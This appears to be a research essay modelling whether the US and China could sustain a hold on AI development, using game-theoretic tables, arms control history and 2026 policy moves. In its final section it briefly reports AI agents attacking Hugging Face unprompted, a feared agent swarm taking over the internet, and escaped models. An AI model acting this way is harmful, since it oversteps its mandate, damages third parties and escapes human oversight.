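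Two rival firms could agree to stop on the same date, but each would be tempted to keep racing until it had proof that the other had stopped. Waiting for proof leaves a firm better off if its rival never stops, and if the rival does stop, the firm has only taken the extra risk of racing until it finds out. Faster detection shortens this delay, which makes waiting for proof more attractive. Alternatively, one firm could stop first and hope the other follows. Faster detection makes this safer, because a willing rival will follow sooner.

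The table uses the same numbers and shows how likely each firm must think it is that its rival is willing to stop.

| Average detection lag | Trust needed to stop on the same date | Trust needed to stop first |
|---|---|---|
| 3 units | 7.5% | 24% |
| 1 unit | 12% | 11% |
| 0.25 units | 29% | 6% |

Suppose each firm puts this chance at about 8%. With a detection lag of 3 units, the firms can agree to stop on the same date. If the lag is below about 2.3 units, each firm would rather wait for proof, and the agreement fails. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the lag is below about 0.56 units. Between about 0.56 and 2.3 units, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even though detection is faster than when an agreement was possible.

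Fudenberg and Koh divide trust, the probability that a rival is willing to stop, into three regions. In the low region, both firms always race forever. In the middle region, stopping together and racing forever are both equilibria. In the high region, stopping first is worthwhile when the rival seems too likely to hold out, so two willing firms are unlikely to race forever. The chance that they do is at most r², where r is the minimum odds of willingness that make stopping first worthwhile, divided by the actual odds. With nearly instant detection, this limit is about 30% if trust is 8%, but only 0.2% if trust is 50%. Once detection is fast, increasing trust helps more than making detection even faster.

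Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, takes the paper as support for sharing and verifying information, as in nuclear arms control. The paper supports a large improvement in detection more clearly than a small one. If the United States and China distrust each other deeply, slightly better surveillance could make each more inclined to wait for the other.

In a real hold, unlike in this model, countries can restart development. That makes stopping first less risky, since the United States could resume if it saw that China had not followed, but it also makes a breakout possible. Fudenberg and Koh leave restarting to future work, so their results apply more to starting a hold than to keeping one.

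### What would show that detection is fast enough

The earlier timing example used a fixed detection lag of four months, which left China three months to spare in a 12-month breakout. In practice the lag would vary, so a cheater could gamble on a long one. If four months is only the average, and China is equally likely to discover an ongoing breakout in any month, it will respond too late about 17% of the time.

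The next table shows the longest average lag that keeps the chance of a successful breakout below 2/9, the limit for a very patient country in the running example. As before, it assumes that China needs five months to decide and act, and that its response always works if it comes in time.

| Length of breakout | If it would certainly succeed when undisturbed | If it would succeed half the time |
|---|---|---|
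| 24 months | 12.6 months | 23.4 months |
| 12 months | 4.7 months | 8.6 months |
| 8 months | 2.0 months | 3.7 months |
| 6 months | 0.7 months | 1.2 months |

If a breakout takes five months or less, even instant detection is not enough, and China would have to decide and act faster.

Rivals could use drills to measure how long a breakout would go unnoticed. A company or agency would secretly move a known amount of computing into forbidden research, and inspectors would try to find it. They would need many drills to learn how often detection is very slow, since a cheater would be hoping for one of those cases. Detecting a real breakout would probably be slower than in the drills, because a real cheater would try harder to hide. Rivals would also learn little from drills inside a company about how well they could detect a breakout from outside, by satellite or espionage.

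How long a breakout would take is harder to measure, because the most direct test would be to start one. A safer test would be to give AI researchers more running time while keeping the number of chips for experiments fixed, and see whether progress levels off. METR could also repeat its assessment at several companies as they automate more of their research. If the speed-up stayed near twofold, rivals that need nine months to respond would have reason to feel fairly secure. If it rose towards fivefold, they would have to respond faster or hold AI at a lower level.

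Publishing how long inspectors take to find hidden projects could reassure honest parties, but it could also help a cheater. A government that learned that detection usually took eight months would know roughly how long it could work in secret.

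## Whether doubt about the size of the advantage restores deterrence

No government could know in advance whether its breakout would succeed, or how much success would be worth. This doubt might restrain it, because a failed breakout would leave it facing angry rivals without the safety of the hold. But a government that isn't sure it would fail may also decide to try. In the running example, doubt restores deterrence in a few cases, makes no difference in others, and sometimes destroys a hold that would have survived if both sides had known the odds.

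### The nuclear comparison

Nuclear deterrence works without certainty. The strategist Thomas Schelling argued in 1959 that an element of chance can make a threat more credible, as the US Army War College's War Room (2026) recounts. Schram (2025) explains why in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*. If its opponent could retaliate, no state would deliberately start a nuclear war over anything less than its own survival, but any conventional war between nuclear powers could turn nuclear by accident. Schram attributes the long peace between the great powers to this danger.

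A small chance of nuclear war deters because the loss would be far greater than anything the attacker could gain. A failed breakout only leads to a renewed race. Holding yields 3 per round, a successful breakout 10 and a failed one 1, so the chance of failure must be above 78% to deter a very patient country. If failure meant a nuclear war worth −100 per round, a chance of about 6% would be enough. Doubt about the size of the advantage could therefore work as it does in nuclear deterrence only if failure were catastrophic, which is much worse than a renewed race.

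Schram also finds that the danger of escalation can weaken deterrence, because it makes war worse for the defender too. A defender may then need stronger conventional forces before it is willing to fight. Fear of war could similarly keep China from stopping an American breakout. Schram expects nuclear powers sometimes to act more aggressively to finish a war quickly, because short wars leave less time for accidents. A government that had decided to break out would have a similar reason to commit everything at once.

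### Only the average counts

Suppose the United States doesn't know p, the chance that its breakout would end in permanent dominance, and thinks p is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.35. Its expected payoff per later round is 1 + 9p, which is 1.45 in the first case and 4.15 in the second, for an average of 2.8. It would expect the same payoff if it knew p was 0.2. A very patient government would hold, because 2.8 is less than 3.

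If p is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.45, the average is 0.25 and the expected payoff is 3.25, so no degree of patience is enough to sustain restraint. A government that maximises its expected payoff responds to the average p and ignores how widely the possible values are spread.

Doubt can still matter by changing a government's average estimate of p. Doubt about the breakout argument can lead it to hold. A government that was sure p was 0.4, and then came to think there was an even chance that the sceptics were right and p was zero, would lower its estimate to 0.2 and hold. Doubt about the sceptics' replies can have the opposite effect. A government that was sure p was zero, and then came to think there was a 30% chance that it was 0.8, would raise its estimate to 0.24 and break out.

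*Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* argues that no state can be confident that its investment in AI will bring real strategic superiority. That is probably true, but a government does not have to be confident to break out.

### Doubt about the timing

Much of the doubt about p would come from doubt about timing. Suppose China needs nine months to notice a breakout, decide what to do and stop it. The United States will win if it gets out of reach sooner, but it can't be sure of its own speed or China's. The table shows its chance of winning if its best guess is that it would be three months too slow, or that it would have three months to spare. The table assumes that errors in this estimate follow a bell curve, and the typical error is the standard deviation.

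| Typical error in the estimate | Expected to be three months too slow | Expected to win by three months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 3 months | 16% | 84% |
| 6 months | 31% | 69% |
| 12 months | 40% | 60% |

As the typical error grows, the chance of winning moves towards 50% in both columns. Once the typical error passes about four months, a breakout that will probably fail becomes tempting to a very patient government, because its chance of success rises above 2/9. A breakout that will probably succeed remains tempting however large the error is, because its chance of success never falls below 50%. In the running example, doubt about the timing therefore can't restore a hold, and it can break one that already exists.

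This kind of doubt restores deterrence only if a 50% chance of winning is not tempting. In the running example, D, the value of permanent dominance, would have to be below 5 per round instead of 10. Aarne and Petrie give some reasons why it might be that low. They estimate that winning would be worth 2 to 10 times as much as an agreement if states valued territory and resources in proportion to the amount, but hardly more than the agreement if states mainly wanted to keep what they had. They settle on 1.5 times as a compromise. With a 10% chance of catastrophe, that gave the earlier limit of 74% on the first defector's chance of winning, so doubt that lowered the chance from 84% to 69% would restore the agreement. If winning were worth more than about 2.2 times as much as the agreement, even a 50% chance would be tempting.

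Leaders may also have less doubt than they should. Schub's *Are You Certain?* argues that certainty favours peace when the evidence justifies it, but that leaders and their advisers often exaggerate how precise their information is. Schub finds this most common when the people who run a state's diplomacy have no part in the estimates, and when leaders have no combat experience. With Aarne and Petrie's limit of 74%, a government that should allow for errors of six months, but allows for only three, would break out when it ought to hold. With the limit of 2/9, a government could instead keep holding because falsely precise estimates had made it certain that a breakout would come too late.

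### Doubt about the prize

A small chance of a much larger prize can lead a government to break out when it would otherwise hold. At p = 0.1 and D = 10, a very patient government holds comfortably, because a breakout brings only 1.9 per later round. If D is 30, a breakout brings 3.9, and the highest p that the threat can deter falls from 22% to about 7%. If the government thinks that D is probably 10 but has a 13% chance of being 100, it will break out even at p = 0.1, because the average D is about 22.

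Doubt about p and doubt about D can also reinforce each other. An intelligence explosion would make a breakout more likely to succeed, which raises p, and might also make dominance more valuable, which raises D. Suppose there is an even chance that p is 0.05 and D is 4, and an even chance that p is 0.35 and D is 16. The expected payoff is then 3.7 per round, and the hold fails. Nearly all the benefit comes from the case in which p and D are both high. Using the average values, 0.2 and 10, would give a payoff of only 2.8, which would seem to permit a hold.

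Doubt about how bad a catastrophe would be, by contrast, favors holding. At p = 0.5, a 10% chance of a shared catastrophe worth −10 per round would not deter a breakout. But if there is also an 11% chance that the catastrophe is worth −100 instead, a very patient government would hold. So a government that takes remote possibilities seriously has to consider the worst outcomes as well as the best ones, and whether they lead it to hold depends on which it finds more plausible.

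### Governments that dislike risk

Many governments would rather keep a satisfactory position than gamble it for a better one. Payoffs in game theory normally already include a player's attitude to risk. To see what difference risk aversion makes, treat the payoffs in the running example as material outcomes instead, and suppose that a government values an outcome x at

u(x) = −e^(−0.2x).

This government would accept a guaranteed 3.7 per round in place of an even chance of 1 or 10, which averages 5.5. If it is very patient, it will break out only if p is above about 39%, compared with 22% for a risk-neutral government. It would therefore hold if p were equally likely to be 5% or 45%, which averages 25%.

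But holding is also risky, because the rival might break out. The next table shows how likely the United States must consider a Chinese breakout this year before it would rather break out itself. The table keeps the earlier assumptions and a δ of 0.9.

| Chance of success (p) | Value of life under a dominant rival | Neutral about risk | Averse to risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 81% | 83% |
| 0.10 | −10 | 42% | 21% |
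| 0.19 | 0 | 18% | 69% |
| 0.19 | −10 | 3% | 9% |

Risk aversion makes a government less willing to gamble for its own dominance and more afraid of its rival's. At p = 0.19, the main danger to restraint is the government's own temptation to gamble, which risk aversion reduces. At p = 0.1, that temptation is already weak. If the government also regards domination by its rival as a disaster, risk aversion mostly adds to its fear, and half as much suspicion is enough to start a race.

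Even a risk-averse government of this kind cares only about the average p. But some people also dislike not knowing the odds, which economists call ambiguity aversion. In an extreme version, a government judges each option by its worst case. If p might be 0.05 or 0.45, it would assume 0.05 for its own breakout and 0.45 for its rival's. If it valued life under a dominant China at −10, it would hold unless it thought a Chinese breakout was more than 21% likely. A government that used the average of 0.25 would break out even if it trusted China completely. Extreme caution about the odds can therefore restore restraint, but only between rivals who trust each other fairly well.

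### When uncertain technology makes speed less useful

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, technological uncertainty makes a pause easier to sustain because it reduces the benefit of racing. Two equally capable states that both pause have an even chance of winning. If one races while the other pauses, its chance rises to 82% when uncertainty is 0.1 on the paper's scale, but only to 68% when uncertainty is 0.2.

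The state that is behind benefits from this too. In the earlier example, the laggard would race unless catastrophe was at least about 3.9 times as bad as a safe win was good. If uncertainty doubles while the capability gap stays the same, this threshold falls to about 1.9.

But a state that pauses in this model can still win, whereas a country that kept to a real hold while a rival broke out probably could not. Doubt about the technology would therefore reduce the advantage of cheating on a real hold less than it does in the model.

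Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, study what states know about their own and each other's capabilities. Each state divides its effort between speed and safety. The winner then uses the technology, which may cause a disaster for both. A number m, the decisiveness of the race, determines how much a lead in performance matters:

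chance of winning = 1/(1 + e^(−m × lead)).

A lead of 0.5 gives a 62% chance of winning at m = 1 and a 99% chance at m = 10. When m is low, luck matters more and cutting corners on safety gains little, so the risk of disaster is usually lower.

States that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, but states that learn they are close sacrifice safety to win. In the paper's main simulation, it is safer for both states to know each other's capabilities if m is below about 6, and more dangerous if m is higher. Complete ignorance is never more dangerous than each state knowing only its own capability. In the extreme case where the better performer always wins, the paper's formulas give about a 20% risk of disaster if neither state knows even its own capability, and about 49% if each knows its own.

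The states in the model always race, so it shows that doubt can make a race safer, not that it can prevent one. Emery-Xu and colleagues also point out that a risk-averse state might invest less in safety if it were unsure how well safety research worked. And a state that knows little about its rival may race because it wrongly thinks it is behind. Their example is American missile-building in the late 1950s, which was based on estimates that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

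Roussel and colleagues expect that doubt about which state is ahead would make a moratorium easier to sustain, but they leave the question to future work. The findings of Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on how much small leads matter. If small leads are decisive, as the breakout argument assumes, there is more reason to keep rivals unsure of each other's capabilities. Yet inspectors can hardly verify a moratorium without revealing something about those capabilities.

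### When rivals disagree

Suppose the United States thinks its breakout would have a 30% chance of success, and China thinks its own would have a 10% chance. Each country acts on its own estimate, not on the 20% average. The United States expects 3.7 per round from breaking out, so it breaks out. A hold survives only if every party's estimate is below the limit, so it depends on the estimate of the most optimistic party.

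This makes errors dangerous even if they cancel out on average. Suppose the true p is 0.15 for everyone, and each government's estimate has a typical error of 0.05. Any one government has about a 7% chance of wrongly estimating p to be above 2/9. If two governments make independent errors, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 14%, and with five it is about 32%.

People within one government may also disagree about the size of the advantage. *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* observes that military planners, intelligence analysts, laboratory scientists and political leaders think about uncertainty in different ways. A leader who wants to break out may be able to find an adviser whose estimate supports doing so.

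Rivals could try to agree on a common estimate. If both settled on 20% in the example, a patient United States would hold back. But China would have an incentive to tell the United States that a breakout would fail, whatever it believed, so the United States would want evidence. The most convincing evidence might be details of how China could detect and stop a breakout, but those details would also help the United States avoid detection.

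### Doubt about whether a breakout has begun

*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) models doubt about what a rival is doing. One state can invest in its military, which makes it stronger one period later. The other can attack first to prevent this. If arming is perfectly visible, the threat of attack deters it and peace lasts. If arming can stay hidden, the first state may try to finish before its rival finds out. Knowing this, the rival may attack even when it sees no sign of arming.

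The appendix, by Debs and Monteiro (2016), gives exact conditions. Let g be the rising state's gain from arming, k the cost of arming, w the cost of a war, and a the chance that the other state sees the arming in time. If g is greater than both k and w, there is peace if

(1−a)g ≤ k.

Otherwise, both states randomize. The rising state arms with probability 1/[a + (1−a)g/w], and the other state, if it sees no sign of arming, refrains from attacking with probability k/[(1−a)g]. The table uses the invented values g = 0.4, k = 0.1 and w = 0.2, expressed as shares of the benefit the two states divide in each period.

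| Chance of seeing the arming (a) | Rising state arms | War | Share of wars against a state that had not armed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 56% | 72% | 42% |
| 50% | 67% | 67% | 25% |
| 70% | 77% | 62% | 6% |
| 75% or more | 0% | 0% | None |

Better detection reduces the risk of war only slightly until the detection rate reaches 75%, when the risk disappears. Below that rate, the rising state arms more often as detection improves, because its rival has less reason to attack when it sees no sign of arming.

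Doubt about the size of the advantage affects both the state that would arm and the state that would have to attack to stop it. In the same example, suppose both think there is a 40% chance that arming brings the full 0.4 and a 60% chance that it brings nothing. The average gain is 0.16, which is less than the 0.2 that would be lost in a war, so a preventive attack is not worthwhile. But the gain is more than the 0.1 given up by arming, so the rising state arms. Doubt prevents a war here, but it also removes the threat that would have deterred the rising state from arming. Similarly, a China that doubted the value of an American lead might decide that stopping a breakout was not worth the risk, while the United States still thought a breakout worth attempting.

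Patience does not necessarily solve the problem. When Debs and Monteiro let the game continue forever, the rising state may refrain from arming in return for concessions. A more patient state demands larger concessions because it places more value on the power it is giving up. Its rival may then prefer to attack, which prevents arming for some time. If states are very patient and an attack would prevent arming for four further periods, a peaceful bargain in this example requires detection to be at least 90% reliable.

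### Learning while the hold lasts

A hold gives researchers time to learn how dangerous AI is, but they may also learn how well a breakout would work. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a similar process with the atomic bomb. In 1939–40, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed. As American officials became more certain that a bomb was possible, they spent far more on building it and gave safety less weight.

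Suppose that both governments have a δ of 0.95 and will learn next year whether p is 0.05 or 0.35, with each value equally likely. If p is 0.05, they will hold forever, which is worth 60 to each. If p is 0.35, both will break out at once and get 1 per round each, which is worth 20. Holding until they learn p is worth 41 and breaking out now is worth 58.2, so the hold fails before they learn it. If no evidence were coming, holding would be worth 60 and they would keep the hold.

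Expecting evidence does not always have this effect. In this example, the hold survives until the evidence arrives if the chance of learning that p is 0.35 is below about 31%. If no evidence were expected, the hold would survive with that chance as high as about 54%. Between these figures, if both sides know when the evidence will come, the hold fails from the start, because neither side wants to still be holding in the last year before it arrives.

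Rivals could reduce this danger by agreeing beforehand how to respond to bad news, for example with stricter inspections or a lower permitted level of AI. If this let them continue with a hold worth 2.5 per round to each, the limit would rise from 31% to about 45%. The plan works only if the new measures bring p back down.

### A cheater who can look first

The breakouts considered so far have all been all-or-nothing, but a government might start with a small secret project and continue only if the results were good. Aarne and Petrie mention that a state could privately look for ways around the controls on its chips before using a secret data centre to break the rules.

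Suppose again that δ is 0.95 and no public evidence is coming. The government that thinks p is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.35 holds, because holding is worth 60 to it and a full breakout is worth 58.2. Now suppose that a secret one-year project would reveal the true p. If p is 0.35, the government breaks out, which is worth about 84 at that point. If p is 0.05, it quietly stops and keeps the 60. If there is no chance of discovery, the project is worth about 71, counting the year of waiting, so the government will try it.

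If the rival would respond to the project by racing forever, it has to discover the project at least 23% of the time to deter it. If the rival would race for only two rounds and then return to the hold, the figure rises to about 75%. A small research project is probably harder to find than a full breakout, and racing forever is a very harsh response to such a project.

In this case, the spread of possible values of p matters, not just the average. If the government knew that p was 0.2, it would learn nothing from the project and would hold. But even a 10% chance that p is 0.35, with a 90% chance that it is 0.05, makes an undetectable project worthwhile. Inspectors who want to protect a hold therefore have to look for research on how to break out as well as for a breakout.

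### Where doubt helps and where it harms

Doubt about the size of the advantage seems more likely to weaken deterrence between the United States and China than to strengthen it, because the two governments would estimate the advantage separately and could do some research in secret.

| Circumstances | Effect on the hold |
|---|---|
| Doubt lowers a would-be cheater's average estimate of p from above the limit to below it | Restores it |
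| Doubt about timing lowers a high chance of success towards 50%, and the prize is small enough that the new chance is not tempting | Restores it |
| The government dislikes gambles and has little fear of domination by its rival | Makes it easier to keep |
| Doubt makes speed matter less, and a state that holds could still win | Makes it easier to keep |
| The possibilities for p spread out around the same average, every party has the same estimate, and nobody will learn more | None |
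| Doubt raises a low chance of success above the limit, or adds a small chance of an enormous prize | Can break it |
| One party's estimate is above the limit, even if the average is below it | Breaks it |
| Risk-averse governments fear domination, and each suspects the other | Can break it |
| Evidence that p is high is likely to arrive, and the parties have no plan for it | Can break it early |
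| A party can investigate in secret and stop if the results are poor | Can break it, even if the average p is low |

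## How rivals have behaved when a violation might bring a lasting lead

No country has yet broken a pause on AI development, so the closest evidence about how governments would behave comes from attempts to control nuclear and biological weapons. In some of these cases, leaders feared that a rival who cheated might gain an irreversible lead.

### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In June 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, its representative Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan to abolish them. An international authority would own or manage every uranium mine and every plant that could make bomb material. Once this system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had.

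A violation could have been decisive because, as Aschenbrenner argues, the first country to build a few bombs would have had a huge advantage. Baruch therefore demanded "an international law with teeth in it". He wanted violators to face swift and certain punishment, and no country to be able to escape it by using its Security Council veto.

Baruch had added the punishment to an earlier American proposal, the Acheson–Lilienthal report. The report relied instead on spreading the plants among several countries, so that if one country seized those on its territory, the others would have plants of their own and some time to respond. This is close to Aarne and Petrie's principle that the most stable agreement gives the first defector the smallest head start. Punishing a great power would have meant war, whether or not it could veto the punishment. Dean Acheson, who oversaw the report, thought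 Baruch's language about punishment added nothing to a treaty and would probably make the Soviet Union reject it.

The Soviet Union proposed that countries first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones, then work out controls. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan never took effect.

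The dispute over sanctions was probably not the only reason the plan failed. The plan would have opened Soviet mines and factories to foreigners while the United States still had its bombs, and Stalin was already trying to build one. Because the plan was never adopted, nobody found out whether the threat of punishment would have worked.

### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945–49

The years of the American nuclear monopoly are better evidence about preventive action than about punishment, because no agreement prohibited a Soviet bomb. In January 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote that a realistic United States would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make nuclear weapons before that country became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control. President Truman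 neither attacked the Soviet program nor made that threat.

One reason was that the US nuclear monopoly was less powerful than it looked and was not, at that stage, a decisive strategic advantage. The United States had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 two years later. In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon estimated that the planned nuclear attack on 70 Soviet cities would reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30–40%. The committee did not expect the attack alone to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe.

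American intelligence also thought there was more time. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one that August. An American aircraft collected radioactive dust from the explosion five days later, so the United States detected the test quickly even though it had misjudged the project's progress by about four years. A government that wanted to stop a breakout in AI would need to know how far a rival's project had progressed, because it would be too late to stop it once the system was finished.

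The United States responded to the Soviet test by building bombs faster, and in January 1950 Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb. The grim trigger would prescribe this kind of racing, which the United States could do because the test had not weakened it.

The American nuclear monopoly offers some support for doubting that a leader would turn an advantage into permanent dominance. Truman held back partly out of scruple and partly out of weakness, and a future leader might have the same scruples. But the Soviet Union did not rely on American restraint and built its own bomb as fast as it could.

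### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958–61

The closest historical match to a hold on AI is the moratorium on nuclear tests. In late 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing while they negotiated a treaty, with no written agreement and no inspectors. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower announced that the United States no longer considered itself bound, but would give notice before testing again.

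On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it did so two days later. It carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest ever, at about 50 megatons. The United States resumed underground testing two weeks after the first Soviet test and atmospheric testing the following April.

Violating the moratorium on nuclear tests could not have been decisive, because both sides already had large arsenals and no series of tests would have removed the other's ability to retaliate. If one side tested, the other could respond by testing too. That threat had not deterred the Soviet Union, but carrying it out left both countries able to make a new agreement. In August 1963 they signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect them from outside the other's territory.

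The Soviet Union had prepared its tests in secret while negotiating. In a speech in March 1962, President Kennedy said the United States could not do the same, because a free country could not keep its best scientists preparing for an experiment that might never happen. He therefore refused to accept another moratorium without inspections.

A pause in AI development could cause a similar problem. If American researchers left for other work during the pause while Chinese researchers stayed ready to resume, the American threat to race would be weaker, even though both sides had kept the agreement.

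### The secret Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has no inspectors. A country that suspects cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention and violated it from the start. Its weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, and much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a violation, but Western governments learned how large the programme was only in 1989, 14 years after the convention took effect, when the director of a Biopreparat institute, Vladimir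 Pasechnik, defected to Britain.

The Soviet Union faced hardly any punishment for cheating. Britain and the United States pressed Soviet leaders in private and later negotiated visits to suspected sites. Neither formally complained to the Security Council, and the United States did not restart the biological weapons programme that President Nixon had ended in 1969.

They could be lenient because the violation did not bring a decisive advantage. American nuclear weapons still deterred an attack, which was one reason Nixon had been willing to give up biological ones. A victim of an AI breakout might have more reason to respond. But the case shows that a government may cheat on a huge scale even for a modest military gain if it expects not to be caught.

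Complying with a treaty may not reassure a rival. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons program Biopreparat, wrote that he had believed the United States was cheating too until he visited American sites in 1991.

### Why inspections can expose too much

None of these cases involved a country breaking an agreement in force when doing so might have been decisive. The Baruch Plan would have created an agreement that carried this risk, but the governments never adopted it. One failed negotiation is weak evidence, but it fits the view that rivals avoid agreements when a violation by the other side would be too dangerous.

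Coe and Vaynman offer a broader explanation in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). Arms races are expensive, so rivals should often prefer to agree on lower levels of arms. In their theory, rivals fail to agree mainly because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating can also make the inspected state easier to attack. No agreement is possible if any adequate inspection would expose too much.

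They find evidence of this problem in Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, great-power rivalry between the world wars, and the Cold War. They estimate that these arms races account for almost 40% of all global arming in the past two centuries. The test ban negotiations ran into the same problem. The Soviet Union regarded inspectors as spies and would accept at most three inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven. The 1963 treaty therefore did not ban underground tests, which were hard to tell from earthquakes.

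In the running example, better inspections could lead a country to stop holding and break out. Suppose an undisturbed breakout would succeed half the time, and inspections let a rival stop 60% of breakouts but expose secrets worth 0.1 per round. A very patient country can expect 2.9 per round from holding and 2.8 from breaking out, so it holds. If more intrusive inspections stopped 90% of breakouts but exposed secrets worth 1.6 per round, holding would yield 1.4 and breaking out 1.45, so the country would break out even though it would be much more likely to be caught.

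Katzke and Futerman hope that AI will be easier to inspect, and they may be right about the data centres themselves. But an inspector who had to check what the chips were doing might learn how to train a better model.

### An experimental race

Experiments can show how people react when a competitor starts taking risks, though they can't reproduce a rivalry between nuclear powers. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people recruited online played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a company forward one step and Unsafe one and a half, and each choice also earned points.

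| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player chooses Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The company ahead at the end won 100 points, and companies that tied split the points. But a company that won or tied could lose everything in a setback. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which its player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

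The researchers predicted that players would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and that a player's taste for risk would affect the choice. The data supported neither prediction. The payoffs may help explain the first result. A player who chose Unsafe once in nine rounds, against a rival who always chose Safe, would win the race with only a 10% risk of a setback, even in the 90% group.

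Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions made after the first round. The clearest was that players responded to their rival's last choice. When the race was level and a player had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. Players who began with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later.

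The effect of falling behind, which the paper reports in its title, was less certain. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. When a player had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, being further behind slightly lowered the estimated odds of choosing Unsafe again. The researchers had not planned these tests in advance, so a new experiment should check the results before anyone relies on them.

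The game also differs from a hold in important ways. Both players earned more points per round when both chose Unsafe than when both chose Safe, so they had less to lose from a race than governments would. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas loss of control of AI could hurt everyone. The players could see each other's choices, progress and risk after every round, so neither could cheat in secret. A winner got a single prize at the end and never gained the power to stop a rival from retaliating.

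The tendency to answer Unsafe with Unsafe seems the most likely to carry over to governments, since the United States reacted similarly to the Soviet tests of 1961. The result on falling behind agrees with the model by Roussel and colleagues, in which the weaker state is harder to restrain, but adds only a little evidence. Governments have advisers, allies and much longer to think, so an online game lasting nine rounds is a poor basis for predicting China's conduct.

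### What companies and governments promised in 2026

In 2026, AI companies and the governments of the United States and China began talking publicly about restraint. As of early December, they had not agreed on a hold.

| | Limits capability? | Can a rival verify it? | Names a penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Employees' pacing statement, July** | No, it is an appeal | No | No |
| **Amodei's first essay, September** | Proposes a slower pace | Partly, through outside evaluators | No |
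| **US–China dialogue and incident channel, September** | No | No | No |
| **White House accord, 29 September** | No | Partly, through outside auditors | No |
| **Amodei's second essay, November** | Proposes speed limits in law | Partly, through audits and evaluators | It would depend on the law |
| ***Qiushi* article, November** | No | No | No |
| **Shenzhen talks, November** | No | No method announced | No |

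The employees' statement helped put pacing on the agenda, but employees can't commit their companies to it, still less their governments.

Amodei, who can make commitments on behalf of a company, gave two reasons for slowing down in the September essay. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without being asked to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. Under pacing, companies would keep training models but take longer to make each one safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so.

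Accepting embedded evaluators was the only step Anthropic took alone. Limits on the speed of progress would have to wait for other companies and governments. One would expect this from a company that feared being the only one to hold back, because making itself easier to check would put it at little disadvantage if nobody else followed, while limiting its own progress would put it at a greater one.

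In November, Amodei called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to seek agreement with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. China would therefore have to accept limits while it was behind and the United States was still trying to keep it behind. The kind of law Amodei proposes could fine an American company for breaking a speed limit on AI development, but it would have no force in China.

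OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control: companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an independent auditor, and have a committee of independent directors oversee all this. The accord sets no limit on how capable AI may become. The auditors report to the company's board, so China would learn little from them.

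The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though it mentions that laws might eventually make sense. President Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei said it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Because Amodei and Sacks disagreed about whether anything more should follow, the accord is a poor basis for punishing a company that did too little.

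Three days before the accord, Washington and Beijing agreed to set up a formal dialogue on AI, with a session planned for November, as ChinaTechNews reports in *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The White House also took steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Neither measure restrains anyone, but a hotline could help a future hold. If a government could quickly explain an escaped model or a strange surge in computing, and its rival believed the explanation, it might avoid some of the needless retaliation that Green and Porter describe.

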